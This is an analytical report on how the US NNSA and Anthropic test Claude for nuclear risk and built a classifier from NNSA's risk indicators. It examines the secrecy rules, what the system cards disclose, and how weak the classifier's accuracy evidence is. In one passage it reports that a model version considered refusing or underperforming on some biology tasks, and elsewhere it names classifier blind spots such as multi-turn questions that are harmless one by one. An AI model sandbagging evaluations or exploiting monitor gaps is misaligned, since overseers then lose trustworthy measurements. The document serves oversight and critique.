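# How the US National Nuclear Security Administration and AI developers set limits on nuclear answers

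## Who decides what an AI model may say about nuclear weapons

AI companies set limits on what their chatbots will say about nuclear weapons. Anthropic, a US company, has set some of its limits with help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began testing Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in April 2024. By August 2025, Anthropic and NNSA had built a classifier, a separate AI system that labels nuclear conversations with Claude as concerning or benign.

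Much of what a developer would need to know to keep nuclear secrets out of a model's answers is secret. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* makes it a crime for current or former government employees and contractors to knowingly pass such secrets to an unauthorised person. An NNSA scientist therefore cannot simply tell a commercial engineer which of a model's answers are dangerous and why. NNSA, meanwhile, does not run the model or see what customers type. When Anthropic announced the classifier, it called the gap between a security agency and a private company the hardest part of the work, harder than the engineering, because the agency had to protect classified information and the company had to protect user data.

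Anthropic describes the cooperation as voluntary and says that other developers are free to copy it. The developer therefore makes the final decisions. NNSA supplies knowledge and checks some of the results, while the company decides what its model will refuse and what happens to a conversation that the classifier labels as concerning. Together they have set a nuclear boundary, which separates the nuclear conversations that an AI system treats as acceptable from those it refuses, blocks or flags.

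### NNSA and its offices

NNSA's *A look at the major missions of the National Nuclear Security Administration* lists the weapons stockpile, nonproliferation, counterterrorism and the reactors that power Navy ships. Three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do much of the scientific work. They design and maintain the weapons and also do nonproliferation research. NNSA's organisation chart of 1 September (NNSA, 2026) shows a federal field office for each laboratory and two separate branches that deal with the spread of nuclear weapons.

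One of these branches is the Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation (CTCP). Its head, Wendin Smith, spoke for the AI work when it became public. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Smith called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". Her official biography, NNSA's *Wendin Smith*, gives her charge as programmes against nuclear terrorism and proliferation, along with the response to nuclear accidents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, also places NNSA's AI red-teaming in this office. (Red-teaming is testing in which experts try to draw harmful output from a model.)

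CTCP normally works on the threat of nuclear weapons in the wrong hands. According to NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation*, the office manages the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, whose specialists are on call to find and disable nuclear devices. A sub-office, Nuclear Threat Science, studies improvised devices, the weapons of proliferating states and stockpile weapons outside state control. Its experts also help intelligence agencies spot troubling activity early. People who do this work need to know how weapons are designed, and they have good reason to worry about who else is learning this.

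The other branch, Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN), is headed by Matthew Napoli. In a July fact sheet, NNSA (2026) gives DNN four tasks: reducing the stock of weapon-usable material, safeguarding and securing facilities with a peaceful use, countering smuggling and illicit exports, and detecting proliferation and verifying compliance. DNN's area includes nuclear safeguards, which are inspections and material accounting meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, done mainly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). NNSA's page on DNN reports that the branch strengthens the IAEA's ability to verify nuclear programmes in 190 countries, reviews thousands of export licences, and has trained 27 American designers of advanced reactors to build safeguards into their plans. DNN also runs testbeds where technical experts train to monitor warheads under a possible future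 agreement, and it funds research on detecting foreign weapons work and nuclear explosions.

It matters which branch an AI developer listens to, because CTCP and DNN might well draw the line on nuclear answers in different places. CTCP staff start from an adversary who wants a device. DNN staff spend much of their week explaining to reactor companies and foreign officials how a plant might be misused and how an inspector would notice, which is hard to do without discussing enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium. But the branches' work overlaps. CTCP also shares knowledge, by training local emergency responders and helping to develop IAEA guidance, and DNN also aims to deny expertise to adversaries. The laboratories serve both branches. In its announcement, Anthropic thanks NNSA and the national laboratories without naming an office, so the announcement does not show whether DNN's safeguards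 and verification specialists were involved.

An older suspicion is that an agency that builds weapons will put the weapons first. NNSA's administrator rejected this in 2026 testimony to Senate appropriators, calling the idea that nonproliferation and counterterrorism compete with deterrence very far from the truth. That claim is about missions and budgets, and it doesn't settle how officials with different missions would sort the same set of chatbot questions.

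### The tiers of nuclear information

The main text on nuclear secrecy is *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a part of the Code of Federal Regulations that the Department of Energy issued under the Atomic Energy Act. It is easiest to read from the bottom tier up.

Much more nuclear information is public than an outsider might guess. The department presumes that basic science, civilian power reactors, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are unclassified. Enrichment technology is an exception, even when it is used to make civilian fuel. Officials can also depart from the presumption.

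The next tier is information that is unclassified but controlled. According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, Congress created a nuclear version of this tier in 1982 by directing the department to keep certain sensitive unclassified information from spreading. A person needs no security clearance to receive controlled information but may not publish it. An agency and a company can share controlled information when they cannot share classified material, which is why NNSA wrote its risk indicators, the list of warning signs the classifier is based on, at a level that Anthropic's staff could receive.

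Restricted Data is the classified category for nuclear information. It covers "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and using that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition is deliberately broad and is meant to apply automatically. New information that fits it counts as classified from the start, until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides otherwise. Ordinary national security information, by contrast, becomes classified when an official, acting under an executive order, decides that it should be.

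The Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary may declare in writing that information from a private source, produced without a government contract, is Restricted Data. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. As worded, this power seems broad enough to cover text written by a company's AI model.

The remaining classified categories matter less to an AI developer. Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name, mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, and the Energy and Defense departments control it jointly. Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information concerns other countries' nuclear programmes. National Security Information covers ordinary secrets and can be declassified automatically on a set date, unlike the three nuclear categories.

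A Department of Energy office outside NNSA decides what counts as Restricted Data, and it must follow written criteria. Its director must consider whether disclosure would help a terrorist or a country seeking nuclear weapons, whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would undermine the classification system's credibility, and whether publication would benefit public discussion, education or economic growth. If significant doubt remains, the director may not classify the information. Officials turn these decisions into guides for everyday use. The Department of Energy (2022) counted 128 guides, 88 of which covered ordinary national security secrets and contained 3,374 topics on those secrets alone.

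Those rules are a little unsettled. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued *Zero-Based Regulating*, a measure to put expiry dates on a batch of its regulations, including the classification rule. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July after adverse comments, but a parallel proposal with the same aim is still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

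Classification rules do not transfer neatly to a chatbot because they apply to information, while an AI classifier labels conversations. A student and a weapons designer may use the same public facts, and a series of individually harmless questions may add up to something worrying. The classification guides were never meant to tell a legitimate researcher from a bad actor, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes as the difficulty.

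### Published and still secret

Under the classification rule, an unauthorised disclosure of classified nuclear information "does not automatically result in its declassification". The department will consider declassifying the information if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. Until the department declassifies it, the information remains classified even if it appears in a library book.

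When classified information appears in public sources, people with clearances may not confirm or expand upon its accuracy or classification status. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) sets out this "no comment" policy for the department's employees and contractors. It defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate the classified information, or confirm that it is classified or correct. Cleared staff may read an unmarked article. They may also collect articles on a subject such as uranium centrifuges, provided that the collection does not consist only of articles that contain classified information. They may not write "this part is right" in the margin and pass the article on. Penalties range from administrative to criminal sanctions. Training slides from EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, show that contractors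 were still teaching the bulletin to cleared staff in 2023.

The policy makes sense. Anyone can find a great deal about nuclear weapons online, but much of it is wrong, and a reader without training cannot tell which parts to trust. A government physicist who identified a correct paragraph would reveal more than the paragraph itself does, because readers would then know it was reliable.

Classification rules make it awkward to share the results of AI testing. Language models learn from enormous quantities of public text, and a model could draw on that text to give a cleared tester an answer containing a sentence that is both accurate and classified. The tester may not point out the sentence to an uncleared engineer, even though the engineer's own model wrote it and the underlying source may be easy to find online. The engineer can receive only less specific feedback, such as a general verdict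 or a list of topics to watch.

The bulletin also warns cleared staff against saying "no comment" selectively, because doing so can confirm a secret. They should instead decline to discuss the whole type of information. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model. If a chatbot refused to answer only when the true answer was classified, its refusals would reveal which facts were secret. Anyone setting limits on nuclear answers under these rules therefore has a good reason to withhold some information that is lawful to discuss. How much to withhold is a matter of judgement, and poor judgement will hurt the people who work with that information.

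### Refusing, blocking and flagging

A developer can put the nuclear boundary in the model itself, in a classifier that blocks, or in a classifier that only flags conversations for review. For example, a history student might ask where and when the United States tested nuclear weapons, and which tests were larger than 20 kilotons (a kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT). The classification rule lists the time, place and yield range of American tests as presumed unclassified, so a good boundary of any kind would let the answer through. The three options differ in what happens when the system makes a mistake.

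If the limit is built into the model, the model may mistakenly refuse the whole question, or give the dates and places but leave out the yields. The student can see this, explain what the question is for, and complain. A researcher can put several hundred such questions to a range of models and count how many each one refuses.

A blocking classifier is separate from the model. If it labels an exchange as concerning, the developer's software withholds the reply or ends the conversation, even if the model would have answered. Explaining the question helps less here than when the model itself refuses, because the user can't discuss the label with the classifier. The student still knows that something went wrong, and a researcher can still count the failures, but it may be hard to tell from outside whether the model or the classifier caused them.

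If a classifier only flags conversations, the student still receives a full answer and doesn't notice the flag. A person or another AI system then reviews the conversation and decides whether it was harmless. If the reviewer gets this right, the student loses only a little privacy. If the reviewer gets it wrong, the developer might restrict the account, and the student may never learn which question caused the restriction. A mistaken flag is usually the mildest classifier mistake for the user but the worst for an outside researcher, who can't tell a wrongly flagged conversation from an unflagged one. Only the developer can count the mistaken flags.

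Reporters covering Anthropic's classifier in August 2025 tended not to distinguish between blocking conversations and flagging them. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, wrote that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of what the tool could block. In its own announcement, Anthropic described an experimental system that monitored a percentage of Claude's traffic and flagged conversations, some of which the company later judged to be benign. It classed nuclear energy as a benign topic. By Anthropic's account, the more likely error for a reactor engineer was an unnecessary review that the engineer would never hear about, rather than the blocked conversation that press coverage might have led them to expect.

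### The people outside

Several groups besides NNSA and the developers have a stake in nuclear answers. Arms control researchers study how states might limit or reduce their weapons and verify each other's compliance. Nuclear safeguards specialists work out how inspectors can account for nuclear material and detect when some is missing. Open-source analysts study nuclear programmes using public material such as satellite images, trade records and official reports.

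All three need to discuss weapons programmes in some technical detail, and most of them do so without access to Restricted Data. Some already expect AI to help. A 2026 National Academies webinar, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, discussed how AI might be used to monitor nuclear materials and plan safeguards. Yet nuclear specialists and AI developers do not know each other's fields well. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes*, written after a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with a group of nuclear policy professionals, found an urgent need for the two groups to build a shared literacy.

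Every arrangement between the government and a developer raises the questions of whose needs shaped the boundary and who can check it. NNSA employs people who hunt for terrorist devices and people who help international inspectors. It could have consulted either group or both, and it could also have asked researchers who belong to neither. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on trust in institutions, without verifiable evidence. Such evidence is unusually hard to get for nuclear answers because cleared experts are not allowed to comment, developers will not publish users' conversations, and users do not know when the classifier has flagged theirs.

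## NNSA's tests of Claude in a Top Secret cloud

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of its work with NNSA. When it announced the classifier in August 2025, Anthropic wrote that the partnership began in April 2024. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic described a formal partnership going back to February 2024. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, setting out how it tested the model and what it found.)

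The two dates probably refer to different events. In a post about a day when laboratory scientists tried out its models, Anthropic said that in April 2024 it became the first leading developer to evaluate a model with NNSA in a Top Secret environment. The agreement most likely came in February and the first tests in April, once the model was in place.

NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic placed a copy of the model in a Top Secret cloud run by Amazon Web Services, which rents isolated servers to agencies that handle classified material. This copy was separate from the commercial servers that ordinary users send their questions to, so NNSA's testers could enter theirs without Anthropic's uncleared staff seeing them.

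The public heard about the tests seven months later. In November 2024 Axios reported that the red-teaming was part of a pilot programme running until February 2025, and that NNSA would also test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had already released that model in June, so any problems NNSA found could only be fixed after release. Anthropic disclosed no findings. Axios added that it was unclear whether such partnerships would continue under the next president.

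### The memorandum of October 2024 and its repeal

By the time of the Axios report, the tests had presidential backing. In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security, later known as NSM-25, that divided the testing of AI models between departments. The Commerce Department would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for risks including cyber, biological and chemical ones. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy instead.

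The department, acting mainly through NNSA, had 120 days to "seek to develop" a way to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. NNSA was to run facilities for classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data and secret intelligence about threats. It was also to write automated tests and keep them current, build an interface for human red-teamers, and work out how to move companies' models into the facilities legally and securely.

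The department had to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) within 180 days of the memorandum and within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at the right classification level. Because the 30 days started only then, a company could still sell a model for months before NNSA looked at it, as Anthropic had done with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The memorandum also required an annual report to the president, with the first due in July 2025. Each report had to summarise the findings on each model, state whether the testing methods were good enough, and recommend any corrections, including steps to stop the disclosure of Restricted Data. The department also had to share its results with Commerce, subject to the rules on classified information. The passage on nuclear testing did not require the department to publish anything.

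All these deadlines fell under President Trump, who took office in January 2025. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, recounts that Trump promptly ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced AI. The memorandum nevertheless was not rescinded until 5 June 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced it "and associated guidance". The White House's stated reason, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), was that the old memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates", a complaint with no obvious bearing on nuclear testing.

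The public text of the new memorandum does not order anyone to test models for nuclear risk. Its provisions on testing mostly concern whether the government's own AI tools are reliable and secure. It tells the Secretary of Energy and others to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises, but the stated purpose is to protect American AI technology from theft and attack. A classified annex, due within 90 days, could include an instruction to NNSA. Trump had also signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that sets up voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. Klare describes that order as a response to cyber risks, led by the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence agency, and does not mention NNSA.

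The repeal did not necessarily end the tests. NNSA began them six months before anyone ordered it to, and the new memorandum does not change agencies' legal powers. But NNSA no longer has a known deadline for testing a new model, or a known duty to tell the president whether its methods work.

### Why NNSA tests in secret

Although NNSA staff could have asked Claude about nuclear weapons as anyone can, a serious test is harder to run in the open because almost every part of it can reveal sensitive information.

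The test questions themselves can reveal secrets. A weapons designer who asks about one obscure step and ignores ten others shows a reader which step is difficult. Questions based on intelligence are worse, because a set modelled on what a foreign programme seems to lack would reveal what American agencies know about that programme.

The tester also needs a grading key. The correct answers on the most important points are Restricted Data, so the tester has to keep the key and grade the answers on a classified system. An uncleared specialist could grade only the parts that are already public, which NNSA has the least reason to worry about.

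The verdict on each answer is the least obvious problem. Under the "no comment" policy, cleared staff may not tell an uncleared engineer that even one classified answer is right. Twenty yes-or-no replies are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so an engineer with a long list of graded answers could also work out classified information without meaning to.

The model's answers may be sensitive as well. Restricted Data includes new information, so if a model pieces together a correct passage from public facts during a government test, that passage might be classified as soon as the model writes it. On a commercial server, the passage would be stored in the company's logs, whereas a Top Secret cloud keeps the questions, answers, answer key and scores in one place.

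According to the Opus 4.6 card, NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance" after testing. Anthropic does not describe the metrics, which could be an overall score or a comparison with the previous model. Engineers might learn from such a figure that a new model is more dangerous than the last one, but not which answers were at fault. Developers usually correct a model with examples of its mistakes, which Anthropic does not receive here. NNSA mainly addressed this by writing the list of risk indicators that Anthropic used to build its classifier.

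The public gets even less information. In 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. In the 2025 announcement it promised to share its approach with other AI companies. The approach can help another developer copy the work, but outsiders need the findings to judge whether the work succeeded.

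### Nuclear and biological results in the system cards

Anthropic covers nuclear and radiological risk in one five-sentence paragraph of the Opus 4.6 card. The paragraph begins, "We do not run internal evaluations for Nuclear and Radiological Risk." Anthropic then describes its partnership with NNSA, says the results inform its safety measures but are not published, and praises cooperation between government and industry. It does not say whether NNSA tested Opus 4.6, how long any test took, or whether the newer models did worse than the older ones.

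Anthropic comes close to a public verdict in one sentence elsewhere in the card, where it judged that current models fell short of a threshold called CBRN-4. That threshold was for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes that it relies on partners for its nuclear assessments, but the evidence it gives for this judgement is biological.

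That evidence takes up many pages. In one trial, Anthropic split twenty molecular biologists with PhDs into two groups, one that could use Claude and one that had only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write plans for new biological workflows, which outside experts graded. The Claude group scored about twice as high, though the graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a multiple-choice virology test, while human experts averaged 22%. Anthropic names the outside firms that designed several of the tests.

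In another trial, experts used Claude to write a laboratory protocol for a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning. It later lowered that figure to 1.8, so a model must now perform much better to trigger the warning. Anthropic says the new figure better reflects the difficulty of carrying out a protocol in the real world. The change did not affect the outcome, because participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures. A sceptical biologist can see the change and object to it, but outsiders would not know if NNSA moved a nuclear threshold in the same way.

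Part of the difference is justified. Anthropic concentrates on biology because it thinks pandemics would have the largest consequences. Biological testing also has no equivalent of the Restricted Data rules, so Anthropic can hire biologists and publish their scores while leaving out the dangerous details. But the nuclear paragraph omits more than secrecy requires. An adversary would learn very little about weapons from the number of testers, the hours they spent, the names of the models they tested, or whether they used a version that refuses harmful requests.

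The cards covered nuclear risks even less after Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in February 2026. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first under the new version, Anthropic assessed the model against thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for autonomous AI. The older thresholds had also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The company thanked external testers, including unnamed "government organizations", for work on risks that included nuclear ones, but the card's summary of conclusions has no entry for nuclear weapons.

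Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, runs to more than 300 pages. Its table of contents lists sections on chemical, biological, cyber and autonomy risks, but none on nuclear or radiological risk. Coverage of chemical risk, by contrast, had grown. As of February, Anthropic had run no chemical evaluations of its own, but by June it reported a trial with ten chemists and listed the model's strengths and errors.

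In its October summaries of two later models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) again reported on chemical, biological and autonomy risks and mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor NNSA. Anthropic does not give a reason for the change in these documents, and readers cannot infer one from them. Anthropic may only have changed the layout, since it never published nuclear results and may have seen no point in repeating that it wouldn't. Alternatively, NNSA may have reduced its testing or stopped it.

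### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf made the best-known objection to the tests in a WIRED article, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025). Khlaaf has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The institute's page of the same name reports that she regards Anthropic's promise as "security theater".

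She argues that a language model learns from the text its developer gives it, and that a commercial developer has no classified nuclear text to give. If Claude never saw the secrets, it would not have revealed them, however skilled the tester was. A clean result would then show that the model lacked the knowledge, but not that NNSA had asked the right questions. A classifier based on those questions would be open to the same doubt.

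As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous nuclear knowledge. If it does, a careful tester would find it 90% of the time and a careless tester 30% of the time. Overall, the careful tester would report a clean result 91% of the time and the careless one 97% of the time. Someone told only that the result was clean would therefore learn almost nothing about which tester did the work.

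However, the same person has learned something about the model. A clean report from the careful tester lowers the chance that the model holds dangerous knowledge from 10% to about 1%, while one from the careless tester lowers it to about 7%. Khlaaf is right that a clean result cannot show that the method was sound, but it is still mildly good news about the model NNSA tested. But outsiders don't know which of the two figures to believe.

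Anthropic has never published the result of NNSA's tests, so outsiders don't know whether it was clean. NNSA may have found worrying answers, which would be compatible with the company's account that a year of red-teaming led to a list of warning signs. If the result was clean, the model may have been able to answer but refused, a possibility Khlaaf's argument leaves out. For its biological red-teaming, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual refusals. Even then, it found that the version of Mythos 5 it used considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic has not said which version NNSA received.

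Medical laboratories address this kind of doubt by running a test on a sample known to be positive. If the test misses it, they stop trusting the negative results. NNSA could do something similar by training a copy of a model on sensitive material inside the classified system and checking whether its questions bring that material out. The 2024 memorandum provided for something close to this, with tests on models with "fine-tuning or other modifications that could enhance performance" (fine-tuning is extra training on selected material), as well as the yearly statement on whether the methods were adequate. If NNSA had run such a check and published one sentence about it, it would have answered much of Khlaaf's objection without revealing a secret.

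### Later models and public physics

Anthropic replied in WIRED that the work prepares for later models. The company wants safety systems in place before a model becomes dangerous.

This is a good reason to have started in 2024. Moving a model into a Top Secret cloud, finding cleared staff who can test it and agreeing on what they may report all take time, and Claude 3 Sonnet was a reasonable model to practise on. But the reply defends the programme without answering Khlaaf's objection to the inference drawn from it. Questions that drew nothing from a weak model might also draw nothing from a strong one because the questions are poor.

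AI progress since then has weakened Khlaaf's premise more than Anthropic's reply did. A model that can reason can go beyond what it has read, as people can. The CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. The White House had a related concern in 2024, when its memorandum told agencies to review how they protect classified information because AI systems had already extracted "previously inaccessible insight from redacted and anonymized data".

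By June 2026, Anthropic had evidence from biology of what a model can do with published knowledge. It asked six two-person teams to use Mythos 5 to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. The sample is tiny, and plant disease is a different field from weapons physics. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a model is harmless just because it hasn't been given secret information.

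In the chemistry tests reported in the same card, red-teamers found arithmetic errors that they had to correct by hand. The model stated quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up, and testers could tell which only by recalculating them. Its attack plans looked plausible on paper but raised problems of scale and untested physics that it could not solve.

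Much the same is probably true of nuclear weapons. A strong model may well be able to derive some results that the government treats as secret, since parts of the subject follow from published physics. But other knowledge came from decades of experiments and explosive tests, and reasoning alone cannot replace those measurements. A model also cannot supply the nuclear material. An amateur would struggle to know whether to trust a derived answer, so a state programme with physicists who could check it would gain more from the help.

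If the danger is that a model could derive secrets, NNSA needs tests that give the model several hours, a computer and a library of public papers. Tests of whether it can recite particular secrets would miss this ability. Anthropic runs similarly long tests in biology and gives its models research tools. The 2024 memorandum asked NNSA for automated tests and human red-teaming but did not specify how long or difficult the tasks should be, and neither NNSA nor Anthropic has described the tasks.

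Anthropic's reply also depends on NNSA testing the later models. In February 2026 the company was still describing the partnership in the present tense. That month it fell out with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and the dispute led to a federal ban on its products. In June the president repealed the order requiring NNSA to evaluate new models. Four days after the repeal, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it called the most capable model it had ever trained.

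## The nuclear classifier built from NNSA's list of risk indicators

After a year of red-teaming Claude, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that suggest a conversation is about developing nuclear weapons. NNSA's testers could describe worrying conversations in these general terms, but could not tell the company exactly which of Claude's answers had worried them, or why. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and announced it on 21 August 2025, reporting 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

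That figure comes from a few hundred made-up prompts, most of them concerning. In real conversations with Claude, nearly everyone who brings up a nuclear subject presumably has a harmless reason, so even if a classifier does very well on the made-up prompts, most of the conversations it flags could still be false alarms.

### Building and testing the classifier

According to Anthropic, NNSA designed the indicators, which are controlled but not classified, to separate conversations about weapons development from benign ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

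An indicator can be useful without being secret. Banks train their staff to notice customers who make many cash deposits just under the reporting limit. The limit is public and each deposit may be legal, but the pattern suggests that the customer is hiding something. A nuclear indicator presumably works similarly, by pointing to a combination of interests that a reactor engineer or a history student would rarely have.

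Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into an AI system that labels conversations as they happen. The company compares it to an email spam filter but does not explain how it works. Developers commonly build such systems in one of two ways. They can give a language model the indicators as written instructions and ask it to judge each conversation, which makes the rules easy to change. Or they can use the indicators to produce many labelled examples and train a smaller model on them, which reduces the computing power needed to handle heavy traffic.

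Next, Anthropic tested whether the classifier's labels were right. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label. The total was more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process.

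NNSA and Anthropic used synthetic prompts because neither could share real ones. NNSA had a year's worth of questions from its testers, but those could reveal secrets. Anthropic had its users' conversations, but a spokesperson told FedScoop that the company generated prompts to protect privacy. Synthetic prompts avoid both problems because no user wrote them and Anthropic can generate them from examples that NNSA has already agreed to release.

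Generating conversations is also more practical than sampling real ones, because conversations about building a nuclear weapon are so rare that a random sample of Claude's traffic might contain none. Anthropic can generate a couple of hundred in an afternoon.

The method has weaknesses, though. Prompts generated from the same examples tend to resemble one another, so 300 of them contain less information than 300 conversations with unrelated people. If NNSA's examples leave out some kind of question, the test will probably leave it out too. The test items may also have been too short. Anthropic calls them "prompts" in one place and "exchanges" in another, so they may have been single messages or short dialogues. Either would be a poor test of how the classifier handles long conversations made up of questions that are harmless individually but harmful together.

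The repeated cycle may also have inflated the classifier's test score. If engineers adjust a classifier until it handles a set of prompts correctly, its score on those prompts will overstate how well it handles new ones. Researchers usually guard against this by holding back some examples until the end, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention a held-back set. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, while Anthropic describes using them only for testing. It could have trained on one batch and tested on another, which would be good practice.

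### What 96% accuracy means

In Anthropic's test the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and produced no false positives. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The classifier missed the remaining 5.2% of concerning prompts, labelling them benign. Axios at first reported the 5.2% as false positives, meaning benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected its story. A miss could let someone who wants a weapon go unnoticed, while a false positive exposes a student or an engineer to an unnecessary review.

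Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts of each kind, but anyone can work it out roughly. Since there were no false positives, every error was a miss. Misses made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning. There were more than 300 prompts in total. Anthropic's percentages would all fit a set of 231 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 12, and 85 benign prompts.

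Overall accuracy depends on the mix of concerning and benign prompts. A useless classifier that labelled every prompt as concerning would have scored 73% on this test. Anthropic's classifier, with the same rates of misses and false positives, would have scored 97.4% if half of the prompts had been benign. Those two rates are therefore more informative than overall accuracy, which is hard to interpret without knowing the mix.

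The test measures the detection rate fairly well for prompts like these. The classifier missed 12 of 231, which gives a 95% range for the true rate of about 91% to 97%. The false-positive rate is much less certain because it is based on only about 80 prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags a proportion *r* of benign conversations would get through 80 of them without an error with probability (1 − *r*)^80. That probability is about 5% when *r* is 3.7%, so the test rules out only rates above 3.7% by the usual 95% standard. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would still have made no errors about 45% of the time.

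Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion, writing that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". But a classifier could flag none of 80 benign prompts and still wrongly flag one such discussion in a hundred, or even one in thirty. The error rate could be higher still if the benign prompts were not a fair sample of what people actually ask.

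### Rare conversations and false alarms

Whether a 1% false-positive rate is small depends on how many benign conversations there are for each concerning one. Anthropic has not published that ratio, so the following example uses invented figures.

Suppose Claude's users hold a million conversations about nuclear subjects, of which 100 are concerning. At the detection rate from Anthropic's test, the classifier would flag about 95 of the 100. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 of the 999,900 benign conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The table shows the same calculation for other false-positive rates, starting with the highest that Anthropic's test could not rule out.

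| False-positive rate | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

In this example, about half of the classifier's flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one benign conversation in 10,000. To show that the rate is that low, Anthropic would need to run about 30,000 benign prompts without an error. Even a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same million conversations.

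Reviewing 10,000 false alarms would also take a person more than 800 hours at five minutes each. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to let another AI system check the flags first. If that system cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct flags, 100 false alarms and about 85 of the 95 correct flags would remain, which a small team could handle. This only works if the second system makes different mistakes from the first, because a harmless question that both systems flag remains a false alarm.

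The classifier is still worth having even if most of what it flags is harmless, provided that nobody treats every flag as an emergency. But these false alarms make the false-positive rate the number that matters most to ordinary users, and Anthropic's test measured that number least well.

A larger test of benign prompts would not have required NNSA's secrets. NNSA's time and clearances are scarce, but reactor engineers, hospital physicists and historians could write thousands of ordinary questions from their own work. Anthropic could also publish how many nuclear conversations out of every million the classifier flags, which probably wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. False alarms cannot outnumber flags, so that figure would give an upper limit on the false-positive rate in real use.

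### Agreement with NNSA

Anthropic tested whether the classifier's labels matched those NNSA expected, so even a perfect score would not show whether those labels suit everyone who needs nuclear answers.

"Zero false positives" means that the classifier flagged nothing that NNSA considered benign. For example, a nuclear safeguards specialist might ask how a government could hide the removal of spent fuel from a reactor. An NNSA official who hunts for terrorist devices might consider that question concerning, in which case the test would count flagging it as correct. Specialists outside NNSA could disagree with several of the agency's labels.

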